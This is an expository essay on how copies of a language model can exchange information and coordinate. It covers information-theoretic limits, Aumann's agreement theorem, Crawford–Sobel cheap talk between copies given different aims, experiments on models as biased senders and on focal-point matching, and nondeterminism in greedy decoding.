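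The general limit is the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$, where $X$ is what the sender has and $Y$ is what the reader has. If all nine possible shifts are equally likely, the limit is $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. A sender that could see $Y$ would need no more than about $H(X \mid Y)$ bits per item. Information theorists proved in 1973 that a sender that cannot see $Y$ needs no more than that, as long as it encodes many items together and both sides accept a tiny chance of error. The two sides must also agree on a code in advance and know how $X$ and $Y$ are usually related.

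The same saving applies to the signals in the quadratic team. These signals are real numbers, so no finite message conveys one exactly, but with the best codes each additional bit cuts the variance of the reader's error to a quarter. Reducing the variance to 0.01 takes about 3.3 bits when $r = 0$ and 2.1 bits when $r = 0.9$, because in the second case the reader starts with an error variance of only 0.19.

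Copies that write to each other in English use many more bits than this. They can shorten their messages by leaving out whatever the reader's context obviously contains, but a message reduced to one digit is useless if the reader's file is older than the sender assumed. The reader also may not need all of $X$. If B only needs to know whether the failure comes before line 5,000, it can already tell from its own version. When only the reader knows which part it needs, asking first can save even more bits.

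### A ceiling that developers can measure

The conditional entropy is hard to calculate for real contexts, which may run to hundreds of pages. For copies, it is more practical to measure how differently the model would have written the message if it had been given the reader's context.

Let $S$ be the sender's context, $R$ the reader's context and $M$ the message. The sender draws $M$ from a distribution $P(M \mid S)$. Let $Q(M \mid R)$ be the distribution the same model produces when it writes the message from the reader's context. The divergence between the two is the average of $\log_2 \big(P(M \mid S)/Q(M \mid R)\big)$ over messages drawn from $P(M \mid S)$. It is never negative, and is zero only if the distributions are identical.

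An ideal reader would do something harder than the model does. It would consider every context that the sender might have, given $R$, and average the sender's message distributions accordingly. Call the result $P(M \mid R)$. The logarithm then splits into two parts:

$$\log_2\frac{P(M\mid S)}{Q(M\mid R)} = \log_2\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(M\mid R)} + \log_2\frac{P(M\mid R)}{Q(M\mid R)}$$

Now average over tasks and messages. The first part becomes the conditional mutual information $I(M; S \mid R)$, because once $S$ is fixed the reader's context has no effect on what the sender writes. The second part becomes the average divergence between the ideal prediction and the model's, which cannot be negative. So

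$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P(M\mid S)\,\|\,Q(M\mid R)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; I(M; S\mid R) \;\ge\; I(W; M\mid R)$$

The last step applies the data-processing inequality to any fact $W$ about the world. The average divergence is therefore an upper bound on how much the reader can learn about $W$ from the messages.

To estimate the ceiling on what messages can add, a developer runs the model over the text of each message twice, once after the sender's context and once after the reader's. The developer adds up the differences in the tokens' log-probabilities for each message, then averages these sums over many tasks. Wording choices that the model would have made with either context cancel out, whereas they would inflate the surprisal. If the contexts are the same, the token distributions are too, and the ceiling is zero. Two different models would generally give a positive figure even with the same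 context, so the measure suits copies particularly well.

In the coin example from the first part, only A has seen the result, and A always reports it correctly. If the model gives each result a probability of one half when it has B's context, the ceiling is exactly one bit, the true amount. If the model is biased and gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1, the ceiling is about 1.74 bits, which is still valid but exceeds the true amount by the second part of the sum.

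A low ceiling is more informative than a high one. If A is instructed to write in French and B isn't, the divergence will be huge even when the messages contain nothing about the task. Computation also raises the divergence. A lemma that A derived by greedy decoding from a shared problem adds no information for an ideal reader, but the model would be unlikely to write it straight after reading the problem, so the divergence is large and reflects the work that the message saves.

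### What a common prior buys

A copy could report its evidence or just the probability it reached from that evidence. Probabilities are much shorter, and a famous theorem seems to imply they are enough to settle any disagreement.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with the same prior, the probabilities they hold before seeing any private evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates to a new probability, the posterior. If the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

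The proof starts with the set of all states of the world that are possible given what is common knowledge. The first person's information divides this set into pieces, and their posterior must be the same number, $q_1$, in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability in the whole set is a weighted average of these posteriors, so it is also $q_1$. Since both people have the same prior, the same argument for the second person shows that this probability is $q_2$, so $q_1 = q_2$.

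Two copies can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which could be four modules that might contain a bug. A contractor wrote modules 1 and 4, and copies A and B want to know how likely it is that the bug is the contractor's. A's log shows whether the bug is in the first two modules or the last two, and B's log shows only whether it is in module 4. The bug is in module 1, so A narrows it down to modules 1 and 2 and assigns probability 1/2 to the contractor being responsible, while B rules out only module 4 and assigns 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge. B thinks the bug might be in module 3. If it were, A would think it might be in module 4, in which case B would be certain it was the contractor's.

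If they exchange probabilities, they do come to agree. A writes "1/2", which tells B nothing, because A would have written that whatever its log showed. B writes "1/3", which makes it common knowledge that the bug is not in module 4. A writes "1/2" again, which is now informative. If A's log had pointed to the last two modules, A would now be sure that the bug was in module 3 and would have written "0". B concludes that the bug is in module 1 or 2 and changes its probability to 1/2.

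Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges of probabilities always end in agreement if each side has finitely many possible observations. Agreement can take many steps. For any number $n$, there is an example in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities for $n-1$ steps and agree only at step $n$. The total amount of text can still be small. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe a protocol of Aaronson's in which each side writes only "low", "medium" or "high", comparing its estimate with that of an imaginary observer who has seen only the conversation. The number of bits needed for approximate agreement depends on how close the estimates must be, not on how much each side knows.

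Copies seem ideally suited to the theorem. Aumann cites the economist Harsanyi's view that people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. No two people meet that condition, but two copies have had exactly the same training. A common prior also lets a reader avoid counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the shared context makes the parser 70 per cent likely, and each copy's private log raises this to 90 per cent. Averaging the two reports gives 90 per cent, which ignores the fact that there are two logs. Chu and Shen describe the correct method for private observations that are independent once the answer and the shared information are fixed. Multiply the two copies' odds and divide by the odds from the shared context:

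$$\frac{9 \times 9}{7/3} \approx 34.7$$

This is a probability of about 97 per cent. B can estimate the 70 per cent by running on the shared context alone.

### Why agreeing is not the same as pooling evidence

Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that the agreed probability is the one the copies would reach if they shared all their information. In the connector case, both agents say 50 per cent from the start, so they agree without pooling anything. Frongillo and colleagues give a similar example with two random bits.

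Frongillo and colleagues also prove that agreement does imply accuracy if the two sides' evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two logs of the same crash are probably substitutes. A lock's serial number and a table that matches serial numbers to keys are complements, because each is useless without the other. A developer who divides a task so that each copy holds part of the answer may well create complements, and those copies should not stop exchanging messages just because their estimates match.

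Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find that such failures are rare. With probability 1, two sides that exchange exact posteriors reach the pooled answer in one step. Unless the probabilities in a problem are specially balanced, each observation leads to a slightly different posterior, so the other side can infer the observation from the posterior. Suppose one type of connector arrives 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The agent that knows which type the customer ordered would then report either 51 or 49 per cent, and its partner could infer the type from the number. This works only with exact numbers, because rounding to "about 50 per cent" removes the information.

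A probability also leaves out how much evidence it is based on. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at first. Someone who has seen one toss come up heads thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen five heads in seven tosses. Suppose A reports 2/3 and B reports 1/3. If A saw five heads in seven tosses and B saw a single tail, the pooled answer is 6/10. If A saw a single head and B saw one head in four tosses, it is 3/7. A and B could learn something about who had seen more by exchanging further rounds of probabilities, but a message giving the number of heads and tails would show this immediately. Chu and Shen measure this loss in general as $I(Y; E \mid C, P)$, the information that the private evidence $E$ still has about the answer $Y$ for a reader that has the shared context $C$ and the exact probabilities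 $P$.

Using someone else's probability properly is also hard. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong describes hearing a partner's new probability and failing to work out what it implies. The reviewer concludes that, in practice, agreement depends on sharing observations and analysis. The probabilities that language models state may also not match how often they are right, so *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* distinguishes a model's stated probability from one calibrated for another agent to use in a conversation. Stopping at the first sign of agreement is risky because agents can fall in and out of agreement, as *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) points out. That paper reserves "lasting agreement" for a state that no further exchange could change.

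Finally, a shared prior can be wrong, and copies tend to misread evidence in the same way. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning auditable, warns that agents built on one base model are "strongly correlated belief generators" that only approximate Aumann's setting. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, model the problem by giving every agent's estimate an error with variance $v$ and every pair of errors a correlation $\rho$. The average of $N$ estimates then has an error variance of

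$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten copies reduce the variance by 45 per cent, and no number of copies can reduce it by more than half.

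## When copies are assigned different aims

A developer may give the copies in a team different aims, for example by telling one to defend a plan and another to attack it. In the standard economic model of messages between parties with different aims, a mildly biased sender can still convey a good deal of information, but only in vague terms. The sender can credibly add less as the two sides' shared knowledge grows.

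### Labels and aims

Two copies differ only in their role labels, not their aims, if they would choose the same action when they had the same information. For example, copy B might be dividing a computing budget among several tasks, one of which, a database migration, copy A has looked into. The instruction "You are handling the migration" gives A a role label. Both copies still have the same aim, the success of the whole project, so if A reports that the migration needs 30 per cent of the budget, B can rely on that report.

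Telling copy A "You will be judged on how well the migration goes" assigns it an aim. A now has a reason to seek somewhat more than 30 per cent, because the spare capacity benefits A and the harm falls on the other tasks. A developer can easily create such a conflict unintentionally by giving each copy a target for its own part of the work.

### Why the sender has to be vague

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and economists usually call it the Crawford–Sobel model. In its simplest version, the sender observes a state $\omega$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message that costs nothing and that the reader cannot check, and the reader then chooses an action $a$. The reader wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount $b$, the bias:

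$$u_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

Both sides know $b$. In the budget example, $\omega$ is the share the migration needs, $a$ is the share B gives it, and $b$ is the extra share A would like.

If $b$ is zero, A reports $\omega$ and B acts on the report. If $b$ is positive, A no longer reports $\omega$ exactly. If B took A's figure at face value, A would add $b$ to it, and if B subtracted something to correct for this, A would add that amount as well. A's messages may still be useful, because this argument assumes, as Farrell and Rabin point out, that a message must have a precise meaning. If B only ever draws one of a few conclusions, every exaggeration open to A may shift B's conclusion too far for A to benefit.

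Suppose $b = 0.12$ and A writes only "low" or "high", where "low" means a need below 0.26. B allocates the middle of the indicated range, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". If the migration needs 0.20, A's ideal allocation is 0.32. "Low" leaves it 0.19 short of that and "high" gives it 0.31 too much, so A writes "low", which is true. If the need is exactly 0.26, A's ideal is 0.38, halfway between the two allocations, so both messages serve its aim equally well. Above that point, "high" serves it better. Neither copy can gain by changing its own rule, so the two rules form an equilibrium.

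The general case works in the same way. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ intervals with boundaries $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$, and let the sender report only which interval contains the state. The reader's best action is the midpoint, $a_j = (t_{j-1}+t_j)/2$. A sender whose state is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its ideal action must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

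$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}$$

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. The sender would otherwise have an incentive to claim the next interval up, but the extra length moves that interval's midpoint too far away for the claim to help.

The lengths must add up to 1. If the shortest interval has length $\ell_1$, then $N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1$, and $\ell_1$ is positive only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$. The largest number of intervals that satisfies this condition is

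$$N_{\max} = \left\lceil -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Sobel and Crawford prove, for a much wider class of payoffs, that every equilibrium divides the range in this way. A better choice of words would not help the sender to be more precise.

### What vague messages are worth

Without a message, the reader's best action is 1/2, and its average squared error is 1/12. When it knows only that the state lies in an interval of length $\ell$, the average squared error is $\ell^2/12$. The state falls in that interval with probability $\ell$, so the overall average is $\sum \ell_j^3/12$. Exact knowledge would reduce the error to zero. The share of the possible gain that the messages deliver is therefore

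$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j^3$$

For $b = 0.12$ this is $1 - 0.26^3 - 0.74^3$, or about 0.58. The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals | Interval lengths | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 58% |
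| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100, 0.900 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A small conflict lowers the share only slightly. With two intervals the share is $0.75 - 12b^2$, which falls smoothly to zero at $b = 0.25$, and the sender can convey nothing when $b$ is at or above that value.

Vague messages increase the sender's loss as much as the reader's. The sender's average loss is the reader's loss plus $b^2$, so at $b = 0.12$ it loses about 0.050 in the best equilibrium. If it could commit to reporting $\omega$ exactly, it would lose only $b^2$, or about 0.014. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, makes the same point about human experts with a small bias. A developer can provide a substitute for the sender's missing commitment by letting B open the files on which A's report is based.

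The cut-off at 0.25 applies to a single message that always arrives as written. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, study a channel that sometimes replaces the message with a random one, and find that some communication is then possible for any bias below 0.5. They trace the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the reader can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt gives the sender a reason to use it honestly. The benefit can be small. At $b = 0.1$, randomly replacing one message in 126 allows three intervals instead of two, but reduces the reader's average error by less than 3 per cent.

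### Babbling

Cheap talk always has another equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody conveys anything. If B ignores A's messages, A has no reason to let them depend on what it has seen, and if they don't, B is right to ignore them. The Crawford–Sobel model has one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum, and babbling is the one with a single interval. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the sender sees the state, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals, but that doesn't guarantee they will end up in it.

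Farrell and Rabin think that babbling is absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. In theory, their job applicant Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if the employer understood her. In practice, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener may not believe a message but will still understand it. The assumption suits copies particularly well because they learned their language from the same training.

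A shared language also makes it possible to refuse to answer. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. An employer who also knew would hire her for that job, which is worth 2 to her, but an employer who doesn't know will hire her as a manager at higher pay, which is worth 3. The game has an equilibrium in which she reveals everything, but it requires the employer to interpret "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the jobs. Any normal listener would take it as a refusal, and Sally would be hired as a manager. So if a copy's assigned aim rewards it for withholding information, an equilibrium in which it reveals more may be less plausible than one in which it reveals less.

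### When the reader already knows nearly everything

The table assumes that the reader starts out knowing only that the state lies between 0 and 1. Copies with overlapping contexts usually know more. Suppose the context that A and B share narrows the migration's needs to a range of width $w$, with every value in the range equally likely. Measured in units of $w$, this is the original model with a bias of $b/w$. Communication therefore ends when $b/w$ reaches 1/4, which happens when $w$ falls to $4b$.

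For $b = 0.08$, messages deliver 68 per cent of the possible gain when $w = 1$, 44 per cent when $w = 0.5$, 27 per cent when $w = 0.4$ and nothing once $w$ falls to 0.32. At that point, A may have the information that the migration needs exactly 0.50, while B's information only places the figure between 0.34 and 0.66. The exact figure would help B, but A cannot credibly give even a hint of it, because an exaggeration of 0.08, though small on a scale from 0 to 1, is a quarter of the remaining range.

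So copies that know almost the same things may be unable to send each other credible messages, even if their aims differ only mildly. B is still more accurate when the copies share this much context. With $w = 0.32$ and no messages, its average squared error is about 0.009, compared with 0.026 for the best equilibrium at $w = 1$. If the copies had the same aim, A could also tell B what B doesn't know.

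The reader can be worse off if its extra knowledge is private. Moreno de Barreda gives an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and a sender that wants the reader's action to be 1/3 higher than the state. If the reader has no other evidence, the sender can truthfully reveal whether the state is 0. Lying in that state would lead the reader to choose 3/4, which is further from the sender's ideal of 1/3 than 0 is. Suppose the reader also has a private signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the sender lies when the state is 0, the reader's signal now leads it to choose 1/2 or 0.65, both closer to 1/3 than 0 is. The sender therefore gains by lying, and the reader can no longer believe anything it writes. The reader's average squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.071 because it loses more information from the sender than it gains from the signal.

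The reader in this example would do better to commit in advance not to look at its own evidence, but once the message has arrived, looking would always be the better choice. Moreno de Barreda proves that, for any bias, a sufficiently precise signal with symmetric errors ends all communication.

Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, find an even stronger limit on communication when there are only two possible actions. Suppose A and B each run one equally reliable test on a patch that is as likely to be faulty as sound. A leans slightly towards releasing the patch, B leans slightly towards holding it back, and A's test finds a fault. If B's test has also found one, B will hold the patch back whatever A writes. A's report matters only if B's test came out clean, and in that case the evidence is evenly balanced. A can then claim that its own test was clean without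 losing any accuracy, and it gets the decision it leans towards. B therefore has no reason to believe A's report, however slight the leaning.

Two copies running the same kind of test are close to this situation. But the result depends on having only two actions. If the choice is continuous and the set of signals is limited, the sender can still be honest when the conflict is small enough. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, by the same two economists, describes an exception in which the reader's prior knowledge increases what the sender can convey, because the message also helps the reader judge how reliable its own evidence is.

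### What shared weights change

In an equilibrium, the reader knows the sender's rule for turning states into messages. Strangers have to guess this rule or learn it from experience. A copy that has seen its partner's instructions can run on them itself, try different values of $\omega$ and see what it would write for each. If the copies sample their text, this gives it the probability of each message instead of a single message.

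Knowing the rule doesn't reveal the state, which only the sender's context contains. If A writes "high" in the example with $b = 0.12$, B knows that the need is above 0.26 but not where it lies between 0.26 and 1. Shared weights can help copies reach the best equilibrium in the table, but they don't make it more precise.

They may help more if the sender doesn't follow an equilibrium rule. Suppose A always writes the true figure plus 0.12. If B knows this, it can subtract 0.12 and recover the true figure exactly. A would then gain by adding 0.24, but B could predict that by the same method, and so on without end.

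Whether the escalation starts depends on how A reasons, as in the dispute over the prisoner's dilemma. A causal reasoner treats B's correction as already fixed, so it expects to gain by exaggerating more. An evidential reasoner expects a copy that can predict its rule to subtract whatever it adds. It therefore sees no gain in exaggerating, and expects a loss of $b^2$ from any rule that reveals the state exactly, which is less than it would lose by being vague. A trained model may do neither calculation and simply follow a habit, which its copy can predict just as well.

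### Eight models as biased senders

In one test, language models acting as the sender revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the state to six decimal places, the bias and the two payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They told the model to maximise its own payoff in some prompts and stressed honesty in others, but this made almost no difference. Including follow-up conditions, the experiment used 39,569 calls.

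A statistical procedure served as the reader. It learned from the logged messages how each model's wording related to the true state, then estimated the state from messages it had not learned from. The researchers measured information on a scale from 0, where the message conveys nothing, to 1, where it identifies which of twenty equal bins the state is in.

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
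|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The figures for the models exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages. The equilibrium figures look low next to the shares of the possible gain given earlier because they are on a different scale. Identifying one of twenty bins takes about 4.3 bits. The two-interval message at $b = 0.12$ provides only about 0.8 of a bit, but that is enough to remove more than half of the squared error.

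The models typically reported the true state plus their bias. At $b = 0.01$, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of $\omega + b$. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. Their reports conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still between 1.8 and 4.5 times the equilibrium level. In laboratory versions of the game, people also reveal more than the theory predicts, and they reveal less as the conflict of interest grows.

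Because the exaggeration was constant, the statistical reader could correct for it, and the sender gained nothing. If the reader had taken the number at face value, the sender would have gotten exactly the action it wanted. The result therefore can't show that the models were honest. It also can't show that they would be exact when vagueness was to their advantage, because the reader had adapted to each model's messages, and against such a reader the sender does worse in the vague equilibrium than with full disclosure. The researchers acknowledge these limits.

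For teams of copies, the test's main gap is that no prompt told the sender who the receiver was. The models had no reason to think that a copy of themselves would read the message, and no language model read it. A reader with the same weights might recognise "truth plus bias" as what it would have written and subtract the bias, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also checked whether the models could produce the best equilibrium if told that it divides the range into intervals and how many there are. An error in the statistical reader initially made even the strongest models appear to convey very little under this hint. The reader took the first number in each message and put all these numbers on one scale, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51.

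At $b = 0.01$, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 per cent of its messages, but the original procedure gave it an information score of 0.17 and detected only two intervals. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues changed the procedure to decode intervals, interval numbers and plain values separately, the score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a simple check of the message text that didn't use a fitted reader. The main results in the table don't depend on the correction, because those messages were plain numbers.

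No model adopted the equilibrium without the hint. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent, while the four non-reasoning models never did. The models may have remembered the formula instead of deriving it, since it is a textbook result. When the researchers gave a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium, only Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to the true partition with any regularity, in 9 to 35 per cent of messages.

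### Announcing what one will do

Copies also tell each other what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for whether the reader should believe such a message. A message is self-committing if the sender has an incentive to carry it out once the reader believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the reader to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. For example, Susan's message to Roberto, "I'm off to Eatery 2", passes both tests because she wants to eat where he thinks she is eating. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

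The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. If Artemis says she will hunt stag, her message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag too, Artemis does best by hunting stag as she said. But the message isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to hunt stag, since that raises Artemis's payoff from 7 to 8.

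Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do", because Artemis would say "stag" whatever she planned. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this argument but suspect that talking would do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. Farrell had suggested earlier that it matters whether Artemis decides before or after she speaks. Aumann's argument is compelling if she has already settled on her action. But if she speaks first, she may well consider what Calliope will do after hearing the message, and hunt stag for that reason.

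Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona, using the same payoffs multiplied by ten and two milder variants. One player in each pair sent a written statement of intent. When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, both players chose stag in 86 per cent of rounds. Without messages, they did so in 13 to 21 per cent, depending on the variant. When senders had to choose their action first, the results were much closer to those without messages, as Farrell had suggested. Politeness alone doesn't explain why the students kept their word, because in a prisoner's dilemma 79 per cent of senders announced that they would cooperate and only about one in ten of those did.

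The evidence is mixed. Charness also reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages before a game with Aumann's payoff structure. They announced stag 81 per cent of the time but chose it 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, players chose stag 19 per cent of the time. When both had announced stag, players kept to it half the time. In a similar game where a player who hunts rabbit gains nothing by misleading her partner, they kept to it 96 per cent of the time. So a message that isn't self-signalling can still influence people, but they appear to trust it less.

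Copies with opposed aims can face the same problem. Suppose two copies manage production for rival firms, and one writes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin analyse this offer between human competitors. If each firm will punish cheating by returning to full production, keeping the agreement can be in both firms' interest, which makes the offer self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also gains when its rival cuts back. Farrell and Rabin note that competition law still discourages such talk because it may well work.

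Announcements can conflict if both copies make them. Suppose two copies must use the same software library but are instructed to prefer different ones. If each announces its favourite, the two announcements don't determine which library to use, although either would be credible alone. A developer can avoid this by letting only one copy send messages. If the copies have enough rounds to negotiate, neither has to do worse on average than it would under the other's favourite arrangement, because it can always tell the other copy to choose.

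The credibility of an announcement depends on what senders do after making it, and shared weights can help a copy predict that. In the stag hunt, Calliope should follow Artemis only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will hunt stag is above 7/8. Charness's senders kept to a stag announcement about 94 per cent of the time, which is above that threshold, but Calliope could not have known this in advance. A copy that has its partner's instructions can estimate the rate by placing itself in the partner's position after the announcement and sampling its own choice many times. The estimate is only as good as the copy's knowledge of its partner's context, and a partner with a private reason to hunt rabbits could send the same message.

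## How alike copies behave when they cannot exchange messages

In theory, a copy can predict what its partner will do by considering what it would do in the partner's place. How well this works depends on how alike the copies behave and how well a model can forecast its own behaviour. In experiments, copies give the same answer far more often than people do. This helps them when they have to match, but they are bad at choosing differently, and trying to predict each other often doesn't fix that.

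### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, though greedy decoding should have produced just one. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8 per cent chance of matching word for word.

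The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A split like this can lead to others.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

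The order of addition varies because the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Engineers often attribute the variation to chance, since a chip has many cores working in parallel and any of them may finish first, but Thinking Machines found that this plays no part when a language model generates text. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same results.

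The company rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 runs then gave the same text. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

An operator can produce exact copies, but two copies running at temperature 0 on an ordinary server may still give different outputs. These differences are unintended and effectively random, and they contain no information about the task. They are also an unreliable way to break a tie, because a copy that only has to name the task it will take may finish its answer long before the outputs differ.

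### Similar by habit and similar on purpose

Copies may give the same answer because they share a default or because each selects its answer to match the other's. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by changing only the incentive. They gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In some versions they only asked for an answer. In others they promised a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, or a different one. They gave each model each version of each task 50 times and calculated how often two independent answers agreed.

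| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Give the same answer as your partner | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Give a different answer from your partner | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The first row measures how often copies match by habit, which is already high. The rise to 72 per cent in the second row comes from deliberate matching. The models often dropped their usual answer for one that stood out more. The number 1 was their answer in 5.8 per cent of cases when they were asked for any positive number, and in 78.8 per cent when they had to match. When matching, they also favoured "e", the most common letter in English text, although it was their fifth most popular letter when they had no reason to match.

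The table probably understates how much of the agreement is deliberate, because only the prompts with a partner told the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the plain question, copies agreed 45 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same models without it.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61 per cent of the time by default, 85 per cent when they had to match and 12 per cent when they had to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 or 93 per cent of the time whatever the instruction. For three of the sixteen models, copies agreed less often when they tried to match than when they just answered. Agreement between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fell from 89 to 79 per cent.

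When two copies try to give different answers, they tend to think of the same obscure one, even though the models wrote sensible reasoning about the need for an obscure answer. Differing should be the easier task, because two copies that each chose a month at random would agree only one time in twelve, and most of the other questions have far more possible answers.

The copies had other valid answers to choose from. Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies that did this agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half the rate for copies that only tried to differ. When one copy used the list and the other didn't, they agreed only 4 per cent of the time, because using different procedures also helped to make their answers differ. So the models can avoid agreeing much better than they do without being told to use a list, though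 even with the list their choices are far from random.

Raising the temperature lowers agreement under all three instructions, so it helps copies that need to differ and harms copies that need to match. Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when the copies had to match and lowered it by only 2 points when they had to differ, even though the models mentioned the copy in their reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at differing.

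Game theorists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point, a term from Thomas Schelling. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. When there was no reason to match, the models again agreed more than people did. When the task was to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

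These results look worse for the models than those of Ballestero and colleagues, probably in part because the main comparison covers a mixed group of seven models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed substantially more. The models also differed from people in which options they treated as standing out. On the Nottingham questions, people often chose options with some cultural meaning, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some structural sense. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better.

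More reasoning did not help copies match. Aharon and colleagues varied how long GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering. At higher settings, it often wrote a more elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in the list. Two copies that both take the first option match only if they see the options in the same order.

### Producing an answer and forecasting it

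Two copies can write the same text even if neither could have predicted what the other would write, just as two calculators show the same result without being able to predict each other. To predict its twin's output, a copy has to answer a question such as "What would you write if you received this prompt?" That question becomes part of the copy's context, which then no longer matches its twin's.

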